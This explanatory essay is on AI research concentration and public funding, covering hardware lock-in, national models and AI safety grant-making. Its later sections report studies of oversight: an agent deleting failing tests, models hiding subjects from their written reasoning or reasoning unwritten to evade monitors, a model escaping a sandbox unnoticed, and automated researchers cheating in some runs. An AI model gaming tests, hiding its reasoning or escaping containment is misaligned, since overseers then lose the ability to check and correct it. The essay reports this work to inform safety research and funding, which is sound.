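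Developers find it harder to change chips than to change models. Many of them rely on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, and have spent years tuning their programs for it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training, using Huawei's only to run the finished model. This is one company's experience with chips that were still improving, but it suggests that lock-in is a greater danger in hardware than in models.

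### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits existing computers, whether or not it is the best one. Neural networks benefited from this kind of luck. Nvidia developed GPUs mainly for video games, which require the same simple arithmetic on millions of points at once, and neural networks happen to need similar arithmetic. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later a Stanford group trained one of similar size on three machines with GPUs.

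Transformers suit GPUs especially well. When training on a text of 1,000 words, an older type of network, called recurrent, processes one word at a time and updates its memory after each, so it has to take 1,000 steps in order. A transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones. That takes about half a million comparisons, but a GPU can do huge numbers of them at the same time, so the transformer finishes sooner despite doing more arithmetic. On a computer that was good at long sequences of small steps, the recurrent network might have been the better choice.

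Hooker's example of an approach that may have lost out because of hardware was the capsule network, an alternative method of image recognition that relied on operations GPUs handled slowly. Nobody knows how well it would have worked on hardware designed for it. ICOT's inference machines show the opposite risk, since ICOT built them specially for its preferred approach and ordinary processors caught up.

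Researchers can also redesign an idea to fit the hardware. Since 2023 they have found ways to train relatives of the old recurrent networks efficiently on GPUs. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, use nine layers of this kind for every layer that compares words directly. An idea that suits the hardware poorly can therefore return in a new form, but it usually has to suit Nvidia's chips before anyone will test it at full size. A government that buys tens of thousands of these chips adds to this pressure, even if it lets researchers run whatever they like.

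### How varied is AI research?

*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, measured the range of subjects in AI preprints and found that diversity had stopped growing in the preceding years. Research involving companies was less varied than university research and was cited more. Companies also specialised more in methods that need large amounts of data and computing power. The study counted papers, which are a better guide to researchers' interests than to which ideas have enough money to succeed. It also appeared two years before ChatGPT and before most of today's national programmes.

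Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable new AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. These figures do not measure how similar the models are.

A more direct test of similarity is whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to each question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

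Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because some wrong answers tempt people as well as machines. Even so, six national models may all fail on the same problems, while still protecting their owners if a supplier cuts them off.

### One laboratory or several?

The best argument for a pooled laboratory is that training a large model is expensive and the leading models keep improving. Suppose a model needs 10,000 GPUs for three months. If five teams split those GPUs equally, each would need fifteen months to train its own model, which might be out of date by then. South Korea had this problem with its 95 per cent target, because the leading models improved while its teams were trying to catch up.

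Governments also worry about losing access to foreign models. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. South Korean officials repeatedly referred to Mythos when explaining the frontier project. A country with a comparable model could look for weaknesses in its own networks without a foreign company's permission. One laboratory is also easier to guard than five, although a single theft or act of sabotage there would do more damage.

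Building a national model does not fully end a country's dependence on American technology. Nvidia is to supply the GPUs that make up 83 per cent of South Korea's planned investment in the frontier project. The American government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to some countries, as it once restricted exports of the CDC 6600, so it could still limit how quickly a foreign laboratory grows. Chips already delivered would keep working, which makes this dependence less immediate than dependence on a model rented over the internet.

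South Korea's results are the best evidence for having several teams compete. Officials and experts could not tell in January which company would have the highest test score in August. Competition also let Motif, a newcomer, show what it could do. But all the teams had far fewer GPUs than the American leaders, and the contest did not test whether a single team with all of the competitors' GPUs would have done better.

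A government could combine the two methods because trying out a design costs much less than training a full-sized model. It could set aside 1,000 of its 10,000 GPUs for ten teams with different ideas, then use the other 9,000 for the most promising one. The full-sized training run would take about 100 days instead of 90. This meets Nelson's condition that a prototype should be cheap compared with the finished system. The test would be imperfect because some designs work well in small models but poorly in large ones, or the reverse.

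### When companies outspend the state

In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital investment that year, much of it on computing for AI. South Korea's frontier project would cost its government less than 2 per cent of that amount. The full €30 billion for the EU's gigafactories is about a sixth of Amazon's figure, and the EU would spend it over several years. A decision by the South Korean government or the EU is therefore unlikely to end a technical approach that the largest companies want to pursue.

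National champions have been outspent by this much before. By the usual estimate, IBM spent about $5 billion on System/360, while Britain's £40 million of launching aid to ICL was worth about $100 million, also 2 per cent of the American figure. More importantly, ICL used its money for an architecture that nobody else was developing, whereas South Korea plans to buy a smaller version of what the American companies already have.

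State support can still decide which approaches survive within a country, particularly in small companies. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, puts the six-month rental value of each team's GPUs in the contest's third round at about 40 billion won ($30 million). LG and SK Telecom could probably have paid that themselves, but it would have been much harder for Motif, which had the highest test score and a small research staff.

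## Public funding and the range of AI safety research

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm as they become more capable and work with less supervision. Its main lines overlap, and *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, divides them more finely than this list does:

- Value learning tries to teach models what people want, often from people's ratings of their answers.
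- Scalable oversight looks for ways to check work that people cannot easily judge for themselves.
- Interpretability studies the numbers inside a network to find out how it reaches its answers.
- AI control designs safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to get around them.
- Research on "model organisms" trains models to misbehave on purpose, to learn how bad behaviour arises.
- Evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves.
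- Monitoring checks a model's actions and written reasoning while it works.
- Formal methods try to prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits.

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay for a large share of AI safety research, and they have the strongest models to study. A few philanthropies support much of the research outside companies. In early 2025 one of the largest, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), invited proposals from anyone, including companies, for better ways to test AI capabilities, and expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million.

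Governments are newer to the field. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. The institute describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It does its own research and funds research by others.

### How two British funders choose

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million. Applicants proposed their own projects within an agenda that included interpretability, AI control, cryptography, economics and computational complexity theory, so they were fairly free to choose how to approach the problem the fund had set.

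ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, began with an approach. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme followed a plan by its director, David Dalrymple, to make AI systems prove that their actions are safe. For an electricity grid, the method would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must not happen, such as a line carrying more current than it can bear.
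2. An AI system proposes how to run the grid and supplies a proof that the proposal keeps every line within its limit.
3. A much simpler program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof. If the proof is wrong, the proposal goes no further.

The gatekeeper can check a proof without knowing how the AI system found it, so nobody has to trust the system. But the guarantee depends on how accurately the engineers have modelled the grid. If they have left out the effect of hot weather on a line, there could still be a blackout despite a valid proof.

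ARIA funded several groups to work on the mathematics and on practical uses, and planned to give £18 million to a single new laboratory for the machine learning. In late 2025 it dropped the laboratory. Ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that ARIA expected to achieve more by extending the mathematical tools, which any model could then use. ICOT had kept its central hypothesis about logic programming for ten years, while ARIA revised part of its plan after about two years, before any staff or equipment depended on the laboratory.

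The two British funds total about 3 per cent of what South Korea plans to invest in its frontier model, so they matter most to approaches that companies have little reason to fund.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives overseers an easy way to check on them. A second model reads the text and flags it if, for example, an agent asked to fix a program writes that it will delete the failing tests instead. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in this method alongside others and warned that it might be fragile.

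AISI has since found signs that they were right. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used interviews with 25 experts to describe how developers might lose their current means of overseeing models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

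Written reasoning is useful to an overseer only if a model needs to write it and cannot easily leave out the incriminating parts. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports AISI's tests of both conditions. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping a given subject out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

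Another experiment tested the most obvious substitute, watching what a model does. Researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of trials, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all trials. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

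In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI still considers monitoring useful, but no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. A hypothetical example shows why a further method would be worth funding. Suppose reading a model's reasoning misses one dangerous act in five and watching its actions misses one in two. If the misses are unrelated, the two methods together miss one in ten. If models then learn to keep their plans out of the text, so that reading it misses four in five, the two methods together miss two in five. A third independent method that misses half would reduce this to one in five.

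Developers who rely on models' visible reasoning have no clearly better method to switch to, so they are not locked in to it. Too few methods work, and a funder can help by supporting new ones, provided they fail for different reasons. For example, reading a model's internal activity does not depend on what the model writes. Ten grants to improve the reading of written reasoning would add little protection if models no longer needed to write their reasoning down.

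### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how training affects monitorability. Models build most of their general ability in pretraining, when they learn to predict a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, they then practise tasks and receive rewards for good results. OpenAI's researchers found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without writing out their steps. Reinforcement learning could make models better at controlling what they wrote.

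Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. If a model gives two successive correct words probabilities of one half and one eighth, its perplexity over the two words is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Researchers also use pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, then called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step (Constantin,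 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but saw three drawbacks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises them with Kaplan's figures:

- Perplexity leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
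- Companies could easily make the figure look worse without making the model any weaker.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

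The last objection is that the limit could change the direction of research. A company that had reached it could still make its models more capable by spending more on reinforcement learning. Safety researchers would then have to study faulty rewards and the habits models learn from them.

Kaplan's forecast is untested because no company has adopted such a limit. Anthropic also competes with the company that proposed it. Companies have already moved towards reinforcement learning without a limit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the progress between the two models came from later stages of training. This weakens the claim that a limit would cause the shift, but it shows that companies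 can advance a long way without improving pretraining, as Kaplan's argument requires.

The effect on visible reasoning could go either way. OpenAI's findings suggest that holding perplexity steady would slow the growth of unwritten reasoning, while extra reinforcement learning could make models better at controlling what they write. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would give at least as much attention to how well people can monitor models and to AI's share of the work of building new ones. Kaplan wants companies to track both, along with overall ability after training.

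Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept most of the criticism of the limit but still support it. They point out that a model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to words containing that letter. Auditors would notice this way of cheating but might miss subtler ones. Larsen et al. also worry that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. They think an imperfect standard is worth having because companies could amend it later.

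A measure can become hard to amend once several companies have planned their training around it. A new measure will hold some of them back more than others, and those companies will have a reason to object. Lock-in is therefore a real possibility, which is a good argument for starting with several measures and a fixed date for reviewing them.

### Can anyone pick the winners?

A funder who could tell which research would succeed would not need to spread its money. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can make one of the judgements this requires, by choosing the better of two safety proposals. They built the test in five steps:

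1. They collected 93 research proposals written for Anthropic's fellowship programme and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own and kept 45.
2. The model wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in all.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each question.
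4. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
5. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence in both judgements. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60 per cent of the pairs. The other models did about as well as chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent on a stricter measure that covered only 50 of the pairs. The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so Fable's lead over the others is uncertain.

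Fable did better, at 69 per cent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Judging from the two percentages, it got only about four of the other 18 right. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. Better instructions might therefore close part of the gap.

Disagreement among the researchers matters more to a funder than the models' scores. Before the discussions and filtering, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53 per cent of the time. The 77 per cent figure applies to pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better, but most funding decisions near the cut-off don't involve such a clear difference.

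Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one did not know about earlier work. A funder can correct such mistakes by having reviewers talk to each other. But 23 per cent of the disagreements came from different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave, and 21 per cent from different views of what makes research valuable. More discussion may not settle these, so the result of a grant round can depend on who sits on the panel.

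The test has limits as a guide to funding. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a judgement that agrees with the experts could still be wrong. The original proposals came from three fields (AI control, model organisms and scalable oversight) and described four-month projects for one or two people. Choosing between two such projects is easier than choosing between interpretability and formal proof. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and the published timetable supports this. A real panel would take longer. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its soundness scores also come from reviewers.

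The low agreement could also be because one model wrote all the proposals and helped to filter out the weak ones, which may have left many that were about equally good. If so, it mattered little which the researchers preferred. Either way, the result favours funding several good proposals over a long search for the best one, and it does not support leaving the choice to a model.

### Automated researchers

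Models are already better at carrying out some safety research than at judging proposals for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each fault had public tests.

Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on a fault for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on several tests for the fault and rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents shared their code and results through a forum and a ranked list.

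The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to larger models and to a test the agents had not seen. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, however, because their best result came from about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not test and revise their ideas.

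Agents still cost far less per hour than human researchers. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting the computers they used to train the models. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours on one idea. A university group with a small grant could therefore test far more methods than it can now, perhaps including some that no large laboratory had thought worth trying.

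The agents did not use this freedom to explore more widely. Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' methods into families and measured how evenly the agents spread their work among them. The spread stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, while scores kept rising, as one might expect from copies of the same model that can all see which method scores best. Giving a new group of agents a human idea to start from did not raise their scores. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that agents may not need experts to direct them. That may be true for scores on known tests, but the result does not show whether human ideas would have led the agents to a wider range of methods.

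The bigger risk is that research will concentrate in fewer fields. Agents can do research on deception or flattery because a program can score the results in minutes. Nobody has a similar test for whether an oversight method will work on a system more capable than its overseers. If measurable work becomes a hundred times cheaper and other work does not, money and attention will tend to move to what agents can do. Agents are also harder to trust when their results are hard to check. Even with strict rules and a monitor reading the agents' code, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, which they excluded.

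If agents take over much of the routine work on known faults, funders could shift people and grants to problems that lack good tests. The Alignment Project's interest in complexity theory and economics fits this approach well, because those fields may help define a good test of a more capable system.

### One institute or many funders?

The best argument for pooling public safety research in one large institute is access to models. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems. A company may be willing to show one government body an unreleased model with its safeguards off, but is unlikely to show it to fifty university groups, each of which could leak it. Small groups must usually work on public models, which may not have the same problems as the newest ones.

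An institute can share some of what it gains. AISI has released parts of its testing software, and in May and June 2026 it announced agreements to work with the Australian and German governments. Another government can use these tools without adopting AISI's ideas about which research to fund. But sharing the tools doesn't give outside researchers access to the unreleased models, so they will still need a way to test their methods through the institute.

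Experts are also scarce. The "experienced" researchers in Chen's study had worked in AI safety for an average of only two and a half years. Dividing so few people among ten laboratories could leave each with too few to train newcomers. But grants can increase the supply. A cryptographer or an economist who would not leave a university for a government institute may still accept a grant for a safety project, and the Alignment Project was partly an attempt to reach such people.

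Common tests let a government compare methods and companies fairly, and a central body is well placed to maintain them. But they also give everyone the same target to aim at. Chen and colleagues found that when agents trained against a single test, the improvements did not carry over to other tests, so the team used three to five tests for each fault. Shared tests should therefore be varied, and the institute should keep some of them secret.

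Urgency can be a reason either to concentrate safety funding or to spread it. If dangerous systems are only a year or two away, a government may not want to wait for long-term theory, and one institute can change its priorities faster than a dozen funders can. By Nelson's argument, however, the harm from delay is a reason to try several approaches at once. Many safety projects are also cheap enough to run in parallel. The fellowship proposals behind *TASTE* allowed $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 for a whole project.

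The case for having several funders is that experts disagree and that relying on one method of oversight is dangerous. A panel that doubts formal proof will reject work on it every year, but a second funder with different advisers may support it. This helps only if the funders are different. ARIA, OpenAI and Anthropic all support AISI's Alignment Project, and in the United States the National Science Foundation ran its 2023 safety programme jointly with Open Philanthropy. Such partnerships bring money and expertise, but they can give the same few people a say in several funds. They may also make it awkward to fund research that embarrasses a partner.

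Many small grants can leave every project with too little money to succeed. If the whole £27 million had gone to the Alignment Project's first 60 projects, the average would have been £450,000. That is enough to fund a theorist and a student, or a few researchers running experiments on existing models, but not to train a large model of a new design that was easier to understand or control. A public funder that wanted to test such a design would have to concentrate its money on one or two teams and decide in advance what result would make it stop funding them.
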